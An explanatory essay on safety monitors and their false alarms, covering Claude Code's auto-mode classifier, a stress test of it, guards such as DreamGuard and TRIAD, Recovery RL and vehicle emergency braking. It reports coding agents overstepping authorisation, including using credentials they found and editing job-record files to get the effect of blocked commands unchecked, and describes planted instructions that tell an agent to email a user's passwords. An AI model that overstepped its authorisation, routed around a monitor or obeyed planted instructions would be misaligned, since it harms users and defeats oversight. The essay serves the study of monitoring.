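Uncorrected scores also distort penalties. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, states with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 have risks of 0.1% and 0.9%. A penalty proportional to the raw score is less than twice as large for the second state, although that state is about nine times as risky. Changing the fear factor λ can't correct this ratio because it scales both penalties equally.

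The correction needs a good estimate of the base rate. If danger is ten times as common as the designers think, the corrected risk will be up to ten times too low. The formula also assumes that only the proportion of dangerous cases has changed since training, so the dangerous cases in use should resemble those in training. This assumption fails if the agent finds new ways to cause harm.

### How auto mode decides what to block

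Claude Code's auto mode is a deployed example of these trade-offs. Without it, the coding agent asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Users were approving 93% of these requests when Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Auto mode leaves the decision to a classifier, which at that time was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows reading and searching files, because they can't change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them with version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the computer. Users can add rules that allow particular commands, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, since these would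 let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier's prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and tells it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

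The classifier decides in up to two stages. In the first, the model, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", answers yes or no in a single token without reasoning. If it answers yes, the second stage gives it the same input and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Neither stage has a numerical threshold that engineers can set to c/(c + L), so they adjust the classifier's caution by rewording its instructions.

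Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| | Safe actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a login credential it happened to find.

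The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can cancel alarms but not add any. Based on these figures, it cancels about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, then over a million actions the second stage would remove about 81,000 false alarms and let through about 104 more dangerous actions. It would be worth using if a miss were less than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm.

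Each false alarm does more harm when there are many of them. If each one caused only a quick retry, the first stage should work alone, because losing a production database could easily be more than 780 times as bad. But at a rate of 8.5%, a session with 200 checks would have about 17 false alarms. Auto mode stops and turns to the user after 20 blocks, so long sessions would keep running into the interruptions it was meant to remove.

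The 17% is also uncertain, because about nine misses out of 52 is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

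### Most alarms are false, and they add up over a session

When dangerous actions are rare, even a false positive rate of 0.4% means that most alarms are false. At the same hypothetical danger rate of 1 in 1,000, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones, and the two-stage classifier would catch 83 of them. It would also block about 400 of the 99,900 safe actions, so its precision would be 83 out of 483, or about 17%. The first stage alone would have a precision of about 1%.

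*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A second agent reviews actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted environment, and OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of them. If 1 in 1,000 of the reviewed actions were dangerous, at most about a tenth of its refusals could be correct.

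Small error rates also build up over a session. If each check on a safe action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 checks is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

One company's experience looks much better. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts from a team at the software company Gusto included a denial. That figure includes both correct and false denials, so at most about 10% of the transcripts contained a false alarm.

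Session length could explain the whole difference. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per check, about 10% of sessions with 26 checks would have at least one false alarm. One Gusto engineer works in bursts of about twenty minutes, and much of a coding agent's work is reading and editing, which the classifier doesn't check.

False alarms probably aren't independent either. A command that looks suspicious once will look suspicious again, so some sessions may have several false alarms while most have none. A 200-check session averages 0.8 false alarms, but if they always came in clusters of four, only about 18% of these sessions would have any. Gusto's projects and settings also differ from those of Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic had changed the classifier since March. The Gusto figure doesn't measure misses.

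### A stress test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave some doubt about what the user has authorised. The 128 prompts covered four maintenance jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. They varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, the user might name the exact job to cancel or only remark that a stale job "could use attention".

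Each prompt had a fixed answer key. The ticket number, owner and environment in the request determined which targets the agent could touch. The agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with stand-ins for the real command-line tools. Another Claude model used the answer key to check every action that changed something. A human checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

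The agent attempted 253 such actions, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones.

Part of the reason is that 93 of the actions were file edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. These edits made up 51 of the missed actions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for the product, edits in the working folder still skip the classifier in late 2026, except for writes to protected files and folders.

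The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones, so across the whole test a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe. Results were better for cancelling cluster jobs, where auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones. Most of the false alarms came from restarting services, where the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, which led to more blocks.

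In this test, 27 of the 49 blocks were correct, a precision of 55%. That is over three times the 17% calculated for ordinary use, even though both error rates were far worse in this test. Precision was higher because more than half of the actions in the test were unsafe. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

Auto mode blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe, when a mistake would affect a high-impact system. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. Under the cost rule, a classifier should be more cautious where L is larger, but the extra caution achieves little if the classifier can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

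Ji and colleagues emphasise that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured overeager actions from ordinary work, many of which are conspicuous, such as overwriting shared history. In the stress test, the authorised target and the forbidden one often differ by only a few characters in a name. To tell them apart, the classifier may need to know who owns a job, which is usually in the results that Anthropic removes from the classifier's input. The odds formula can adjust for danger being more common in the test, but not for the dangerous actions being harder to recognise.

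Both figures describe auto mode in spring 2026, and the stress test covers one agent model, four artificial jobs and one run per prompt. The true miss rate for a user who often makes vague requests could be anywhere between the two figures.

### Comparing the classifier with people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with 1,053 paid professional testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

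The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed, so adding their judgement to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Each faced only one dangerous command, and it was obvious, so the study provides little evidence about the ambiguous cases in the stress test. The comparison also measures only catches, not false alarms. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product and used it to support making auto mode the default. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

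Records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Base rates help explain why people did so poorly. Asking for approval before every command raises an alarm every time, so its precision is no higher than the base rate of dangerous commands. Approving without reading is almost always harmless, and by August users were approving 97% of requests. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

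This changes where the threshold should sit for any system whose alarms go to a person. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm and every correct alarm prevents the harm, the threshold is 0.1%. If people act on only 13.6% of correct alarms, the threshold rises to about 0.7%, and if they act on only 5%, it rises to about 2%. If a designer sets the threshold very low to catch all dangers, users may therefore end up preventing almost none of them.

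## What happens when the blocked action was the necessary one?

A veto makes an agent safer only if whatever happens instead is less dangerous than the blocked action. The threshold rules so far treat a block as a small, fixed loss, such as a missed delivery. But a car keeps moving while software blocks its driver's choices, so what happens instead can also be dangerous.

Let p be the probability that the proposed action leads to a catastrophe, and q the probability that its replacement does. As before, L is the cost of the catastrophe and c the cost of the interruption. Allowing the action costs pL on average, and blocking it costs qL + c. Blocking is therefore better when

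p > q + c/L

Suppose a car can swerve around a pedestrian with a 5% risk of a crash, or stay in its lane with a 60% risk. A predictor with a 1% threshold flags the swerve, and the veto keeps the car in its lane, making a crash twelve times as likely. This can happen even if the predictor's score is perfectly accurate, because the threshold is fixed and doesn't account for the higher risk of staying in the lane.

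### When doing nothing is safe

If a guard stops an agent from deleting a file, q is close to zero because the user can delete the file later. Sending an email or publishing a document can usually wait too, so a fixed threshold works reasonably well for many of the actions that language-model agents take.

Stopping a database migration can be safe at one step and dangerous at the next. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new table. It copies the records, renames the old table, and then changes the website's settings to read from the new one. Renaming the table and changing the settings both look risky on a live system. If the guard blocks the renaming, the shop carries on as before. But if it allows the renaming and blocks the settings change, the website keeps using the old table name, which no longer exists. Customers then can't log in, and the blocked command was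 the quickest way to fix that.

Engineers can keep q low by putting such steps in a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. If one step is blocked, the database then undoes the earlier ones. When the steps span several systems and no transaction can cover them, judging the whole plan before the first step is safer than judging each step as it comes up.

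### When the predictor flags every action

Suppose the parcel robot is rolling towards the edge of the loading dock at one metre a second. It has 0.6 metres left and needs 0.5 metres to stop, and the floor may be wet. The alarm threshold is 0.1, and the predictor gives these scores:

| Action | Predicted risk of a fall |
|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.99 |
| Hold speed | 0.95 |
| Brake gently | 0.70 |
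| Turn left | 0.40 |
| Brake hard | 0.15 |

All five actions are flagged in this state, so a veto on flagged actions leaves the robot with none it can take. One of the filters that Thananjeyan and colleagues tested draws actions from the policy until one scores below the threshold, and here none would. Meanwhile the motors keep following their last command, which was to hold speed. Refusing all five actions therefore has the same effect as choosing to hold speed, at a 95% risk.

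The simplest remedy is a fixed safe action that the designers choose in advance, such as braking hard. It needs no training, and engineers can test it thoroughly. But it protects the robot only while it is still feasible, and with 0.4 metres left, it is too late to brake.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) deals with this by checking the fallback before the robot needs it. The robot has four legs, and its fallback is to stop. Before each command runs, a filter simulates the stopping manoeuvre that could follow and compares the robot's position at 20 future moments with 120 laser distance readings. If the command would leave too little room to stop, the filter makes the smallest correction that meets its safety condition. In unfamiliar simulated environments, the robot's success rate was up to 42 percentage points higher than with one recent method and up to 61 points higher than with another.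 On two real courses, it succeeded in 73% and 77% of runs. The filter calculates danger from a simplified model of the robot's motion instead of learning it, and the safety proof covers only that model.

Another option is to take the action with the lowest predicted risk, which here is also braking hard. This requires only that the predictor rank the actions correctly. If it overestimates every risk by 10 percentage points, the choice stays the same. However, picking the lowest of many scores favours actions whose danger the predictor underestimates. Suppose 100 manoeuvres all carry a 50% risk, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest score will be around 25%, but the manoeuvre that receives it still carries a 50% risk.

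Asking a human works if there is time to wait for an answer. A file deletion can wait overnight, but the robot will reach the edge in 0.6 seconds.

Termination removes the danger if the danger comes only from what the agent would do next. For example, ending a program stops it from deleting more files. But cutting power to a robot rolling toward an edge lets it coast over, unless it has brakes that engage when the power fails. Similarly, terminating an agent halfway through a website migration leaves the site broken.

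Unlike a single fixed action, a learned recovery policy can combine several steps, such as braking and then turning along the edge, and adapt them to the robot's speed and position. But it has to learn how to behave close to a catastrophe, where it is hard to practice safely.

### How Recovery RL switches policies

Recovery RL, the method from Thananjeyan and colleagues, switches between its task policy and its recovery policy according to the safety critic's score, Q(s, a). The recovery set contains every combination of state and action whose score exceeds the threshold ε. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and the system follows this rule:

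- If Q(s, a) ≤ ε, execute the task policy's action.
- If Q(s, a) > ε, execute an action from the recovery policy instead.

The recovery set contains combinations of state and action, so the same state can trigger recovery for one action and not for another. For a robot facing a wall half a metre away, driving forward may be in the set while reversing is not. The rule checks only the action that the task policy proposes. Training pushes the recovery policy towards actions with low scores, but the rule does not check that the recovery action scores below the threshold, or even that it is safer than the action it replaces.

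The critic scores the two policies as a pair, because the recovery policy can always take over from the task policy. A better recovery policy therefore lowers the danger scores and gives the task policy more freedom to act, as a better backup controller did for the gas turbine.

Replacing a task policy's actions can keep it from learning from its mistakes. Suppose the task policy proposes accelerating, the recovery policy brakes instead, and the robot slows down. If the training data record the action as braking, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action with the outcome, so the task policy learns that trying to accelerate there slows the robot down. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed a test in which it had to pull out a block.

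Before the task policy starts learning, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded examples that include violations, the events the robot must avoid. For the navigation tasks, the researchers produced these examples by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements near the target. The block data contained 20,000 steps, but the method still worked well with 1,000. It did much worse without this pretraining.

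### What the experiments found

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In four, the agent had to navigate around obstacles or through mazes, in one case using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of them it also had to avoid a moving arm. They also tested the method on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles.

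The Recovery RL paper measured the ratio of successes to violations during training, after adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about three times on the surgical robot, although the robot comparison covers only two other methods and three runs of each.

The ratio leaves out the violations in the preparatory data, which contained between 363 and 3,466 violating states per simulated task. The other methods that used a safety critic received the same data. A method can also raise its ratio by being cautious. In the moving-arm task, Recovery RL completed fewer tasks than the best alternative.

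The choice of recovery policy mattered most in the block tasks. A model-free policy, which directly learned actions with low danger scores, did much worse than one that planned 15 steps ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. One misleadingly low score has less influence on a plan that adds up the scores of many steps than on a choice of the least-flagged action.

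They also recorded who was in control when violations happened:

| Task | Share of violations during recovery, model-free version | Share of violations during recovery, planning version |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Block | 95% | 98% |
| Block with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

When violations occurred in the maze and ordinary block tasks, the critic had usually raised an alarm, but the recovery policy failed to prevent them. These figures don't show whether the alarm came too late or the recovery policy responded badly. On the surgical robot, all the violations happened without an alarm, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

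Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging because a system that detects danger could call a human when recovery is hard to learn. This would help only if the alarm came early enough for the person to respond, and the maze critic gives at most two steps' warning, which leaves little time.

### Emergency braking in road vehicles

Road vehicles can cause harm both by acting too late and by acting without cause. The systems in these cases were only partly learned. Trained models can help them recognise objects, but engineers write many of the rules for when the vehicle brakes.

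On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's recorded data. The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each switch, it stopped using the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

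As its design required, the system then held back from braking for one second of "action suppression". During that second, it was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. Uber's unit told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and received no alert when the delay began.

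When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. Its rules allowed maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Without the delay, immediate braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit at 30 to 35 mph.

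The failure to predict her path mattered more than the delay, because a car braking at that maximum can stop from 44 mph in about three seconds. After the crash, Uber's unit changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it and to allow maximum braking to lessen an impact.

The worry about false alarms had a basis. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has investigated several vehicles that reportedly braked for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. The regulator reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the problem. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said most false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph. Trucks of the same models and years that used another braking system,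 OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims, which suggests that better design can reduce false braking.

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) describes similar complaints about the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas. Of 187 reports, four involved injuries and one involved a crash. Both documents opened a more detailed stage of investigation, so they record allegations, not established causes. They also don't count the crashes the braking systems prevented, so they can't show whether the systems did more harm than good.

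A false alarm can be much less harmful when a person can override it at once. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry, covering 695,000 Teslas, into unexpected slowdowns under cruise control or driver assistance. The regulator distinguishes these slowdowns from emergency braking. Complaints covered about 25,900 vehicles and typically described a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the slowdown, and the regulator identified no collisions. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it did not rule out a defect.

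### Softer responses for language-model agents

A language-model agent can often pause and try something else without much harm. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running unattended, with no way to ask, auto mode ends the process. At auto mode's measured false alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 checks on average. Three in a row would be extremely unlikely if each check were independent, but a retry often resembles the action just blocked. If the classifier wrongly blocks half of all retries, one false alarm in four leads to three consecutive blocks. In an unattended migration, that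 could end the process after only one of two steps that both need to be completed.

Auto mode sometimes warns the agent instead of blocking it. A separate scanner looks for planted instructions in web pages, files and other tool results, and adds a warning to suspicious text before the agent reads it. When a helper agent finishes a job and the classifier flags its work, the main agent gets the results with a warning. Anthropic's account gives no figure for how many tasks deny-and-continue saves.

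*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that forecasts how risk will develop over the agent's run and returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK. It returns BLOCK when the immediate danger is above a strict threshold, and HOLD when a combined score that includes danger built up over earlier steps is above a separate threshold. HOLD is meant to trigger a cautious response to uncertain or accumulating evidence. In the published algorithm, however, HOLD and BLOCK both end the loop before the action runs, so the distinction doesn't yet help the agent finish its task.

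Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 52 harmless cases and 48 unsafe ones. Without a guard, the agent completed 49 of the harmless tasks and behaved safely in 9 of the unsafe cases. With DreamGuard, it completed 47 and behaved safely in 35. With GuardAgent, another guard in the same test, it completed 40 and behaved safely in 24. Lin and colleagues note that DreamGuard doesn't propose a safe replacement action, and that adding this could reduce disruption.

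### Keeping the harmless part of a task

Blocking a whole plan is especially wasteful when only part of it is harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a planted instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger. If the agent plans to do both, blocking the plan protects the passwords but also stops the agent from writing the summary.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIAD, a system for such cases. Before each action, a guard model reads the user's task, the history, the available tools and the agent's plan. It compares the plan with what the user wanted, checks for security problems, and returns written feedback with one of three decisions. PROCEED lets the action run. REFUSE tells the agent to decline a request that is harmful as a whole. UPDATE sends the feedback to the agent,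 which revises its plan and submits it for another check. In the example, the feedback would tell the agent to drop the email and finish the summary.

The agent can make up to three such attempts, and if none passes, the run ends without executing the action. In the paper's tests, 93% of UPDATE decisions needed only one more round, and 2.5% reached the limit.

Sun and colleagues tested four agents on combinations of 51 ordinary tasks and 40 malicious instructions. They placed the malicious instructions either in the user's request or in the results of a tool. These are the averages across both kinds of attack:

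| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| TRIAD's procedure with an untrained guard model | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| TRIAD with its trained guard model | 10.4% | 68.6% |

The untrained guard stopped the most attacks but saved no tasks, because it tended to treat partly harmful plans as entirely harmful. Sun and colleagues then trained the same model on examples of agents' behaviour with written feedback, which taught it to ask for revisions. This raised task completion by about 42 percentage points, but it also increased the share of attacks let through by about 5 points. The trained guard is the better choice in this test if a successful attack is less than about 8.5 times as bad as a lost task. If the attack could leak every customer's data, the untrained guard would be better. Every task in the test contained an attack, so that ratio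 doesn't apply to ordinary use, where most tasks contain none.

The benefit also depends on the agent. When the malicious instructions came from tool results, an agent based on the model Kimi 2.5 completed 58% of its tasks without a guard and 75% with TRIAD. GPT-5.1 improved only from 70% to 73%, because it already resisted most of these attacks.

The content of the feedback also appears to matter. ToolSafe, the feedback-based guard from Mou and colleagues, reduced the Kimi agent's completion rate in the same test from 58% to 10%. Sun and colleagues point out that ToolSafe's feedback is a generic hint to try safer tools, whereas TRIAD's explains what is wrong with the plan. In Mou and colleagues' own experiments, however, ToolSafe increased the number of tasks completed under attack. Each team tested its own system on a benchmark it had chosen, so the size of TRIAD's advantage is uncertain.

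## Why do false alarms persist, and can measured uncertainty reduce them?

False alarms persist because an agent that avoids a flagged action gets no evidence that the action was safe. Measuring uncertainty can show which alarms rest on little evidence, and in one set of robot experiments it reduced both accidents and false alarms. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and a system that stops when it is uncertain can leave its early mistakes uncorrected.

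### How avoidance preserves an error

Suppose the parcel robot has 1,000 possible manoeuvres, of which 900 are safe and 100 would damage its load. Its predictor is wrong about a tenth of each group, so it flags 90 safe manoeuvres and allows 10 damaging ones. A veto blocks every flagged manoeuvre, and over the next few months the robot tries all the others. When the 10 damaging ones harm the load, the engineers add those outcomes to the training data, and the retrained predictor flags them. The robot never performs the 90 safe manoeuvres that were flagged, so it collects no data that would correct those false alarms.

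The miss rate has fallen from 10% to zero, but the false positive rate is still 10%, and 90 of the predictor's 190 alarms are false. Its predictions match all 820 outcomes in the log, so the log doesn't reveal the false alarms.

Retraining can even add false alarms, because a neural network generalises from each accident to similar cases. If each of the 10 accidents leads the predictor to flag three more safe manoeuvres, the false positive rate rises to 13%. Retraining does correct misses, but only after each has led to an accident, and even one catastrophic accident may be unacceptable.

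The loop is weaker when the predictor imposes a penalty rather than a veto. An agent in training usually takes some random actions, so it still occasionally enters penalised states and records what happens there, which a veto would prevent.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They proposed it as an explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk.

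The effect can appear even when the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. If the option's true average is zero and the first two results average +1, the expected average after all twelve is 1/6. If the first two average −1, the expected average after all three is −2/3, because fewer later results dilute the bad start. When the results have a standard deviation of 1, about 59% of learners who follow this rule end up with a negative average.

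Denrell proves that this bias arises for any distribution of results, as long as a better first impression always leads to more trials. The bias fades if the learner keeps collecting samples, but a veto stops the sampling, so the error stays.

### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call the same problem selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. Courts use risk tools to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, but nobody can observe this for defendants who stay in jail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a medical version. Doctors reach a definite diagnosis only for the patients they decide to test, and a model's accuracy on those patients can differ substantially from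 its accuracy on everyone else.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a small example that retraining on only the available outcomes can make a model worse. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The lender's model has a single setting that controls how strongly it favours the rarer type. At zero it accepts everyone, which is also the best setting when all outcomes are known. If the setting starts anywhere above zero, the lender accepts only the rarer type. Because they all repay, retraining on their loans pushes the setting to its maximum. The lender then rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its records show a perfect repayment rate.

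Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the rejected applicants in the training data. Nobody knows whether they would have repaid, so the lender assumes a range of probabilities for each one and trains against a worst case within that range. For a standard linear model, this limits the error from one round of retraining to a constant times the share of applicants rejected times the average width of the range. The limit is loose when the lender knows nothing about the rejected applicants, because the range then runs from 0 to 1. In simulated lending, the method performed nearly as well as training with every outcome known.

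*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, 2021) describes another remedy, optimism. The lender provisionally labels each new applicant as a good customer, retrains the model with that label included, and lends if the retrained model approves. Strong evidence against similar applicants can outweigh the label. When there is little evidence either way, the lender tends to approve the loan and learns from the result.

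A lender can afford this because one bad loan is a small loss. For an agent, the value of a trial depends on how often the action will come up again. Suppose a flagged action will come up 1,000 times, and there is a 0.1% chance that it is always harmful and a 99.9% chance that it is always safe. If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, the cost rule for a single decision is to block the action. But the expected harm from allowing it once is only as bad as 10 needless blocks, and the trial prevents 1,000 of them if the action proves safe. If the harm is 10 million times as bad as a needless block, the expected harm is as bad as 10,000 needless blocks, so the trial isn't worth it.

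For the worst catastrophes, the missing label therefore has to come from another source, such as a simulation or a person's judgement. A person can often tell from reading a blocked shell command that it was harmless, but judging a robot's blocked movement from a list of motor commands is much harder.

### When the predictor judges the wrong policy

Some false alarms arise because the predictor assumes that an incompetent policy will stay in control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of Recovery RL, which switches between a task policy and a recovery policy. In their account, its critic estimates what would happen if the task policy carried on after the action. Early in training, the task policy handles most situations badly, so states where it has had little practice look dangerous. The agent then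 avoids them, and the critic never gets the examples that would correct it.

They compare this to a beginner who runs off several narrow roads, decides that narrow roads are dangerous and stops practising on them. The beginner could practise there safely with an instructor ready to take the wheel, so the alarm should depend on whether the instructor could still rescue the car.

The problem is smaller if the critic scores the two policies as a pair, as Thananjeyan and colleagues describe, and learns how much the recovery policy helps.

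Zhang and colleagues' method, DEA-RRL, trains the critic on the recovery policy alone. They call a state a dead end if failure can no longer be avoided from it. Suppose nothing in the environment is random, the recovery policy is perfect, and failure always follows within H steps of entering a dead end. An action that leads to a safe state scores 0, because the recovery policy could keep the agent safe from there. An action that leads into a dead end scores at least γᴴ, where γ is the critic's discount factor. With γ = 0.7 and H = 5, that is 0.17. A threshold of γᴴ therefore blocks every action that leads into a dead end and no others. If the critic is trained on a worse policy, scores can rise but not fall, so the same threshold can also block safe actions.

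To test this, Zhang and colleagues took task policies that had already learned simulated navigation tasks without any safety mechanism. They then added the critic and recovery policy from each method and ran 500 test episodes:

| Task | Steps overridden, Recovery RL | Steps overridden, DEA-RRL | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 41.7% | 0.9% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
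| DynamicEnv | 67.1% | 24.2% | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 54.6% | 27.5% | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 61.4% | 33.4% | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 98.7% | 78.0% | 0.8 | 13.3 |

In StaticEnv neither version had any violations, so nearly all of Recovery RL's interventions there were probably unnecessary. DEA-RRL's extra freedom raised the violation rate in DynamicEnv from 0.4% to 3.2%, but in PointGoal1 the rate fell from 11.6% to zero.

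The switch to judging the recovery policy explains only part of DEA-RRL's improvement. A version of Recovery RL that made the same switch became much less cautious but still intervened often and earned little reward. DEA-RRL also trains its critic without relying on scores for actions missing from the recorded data. That data consisted of two million steps, half from random actions and half from an agent trained without safety constraints. This much data would be hard to collect on a real robot.

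### Constant fear and flexible fear

A badly set alarm can affect an agent's behaviour, as Sanchez showed by training an agent with a fear-like penalty. The agent had to reach a goal in a simulated street scene, where entering a dangerous area ended the episode but gave no other signal. A memory network had learned from 38 short sequences that approached the danger and 38 that did not. The agent lost reward whenever the similarity between its last three views and the dangerous sequences exceeded a threshold.

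Episodes lasted 129 steps on average, out of a maximum of 150, with a threshold of 0.25, and 108 steps with a threshold of 0.95. The evidence for a steady trend is thin, since episodes were longest, at 135 steps, with a middle threshold of 0.60, and the agent hardly ever reached the goal at any setting. Sanchez compares the low setting to generalised anxiety disorder, in which patients may link danger to irrelevant details and so feel constantly at risk.

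A penalty based on single images instead of sequences never fell to zero, so the agent lost a little reward wherever it went. Episodes shortened to 61 steps because walking into the danger was the quickest way to end the penalty. A false alarm that is present everywhere can thus push an agent towards the outcome it was meant to prevent.

Research on human fear suggests making caution adjustable. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that learn about rewards and separately learn to fear places where they have been hurt. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly fear makes them withdraw. In a grid world, a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced the agent's pain but slowed its progress to the goal. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. The simulations also included a maze with a small reward on one side and a reward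 ten times as large behind painful squares on the other. Fearful agents rarely explored the painful side and learned little about the larger reward.

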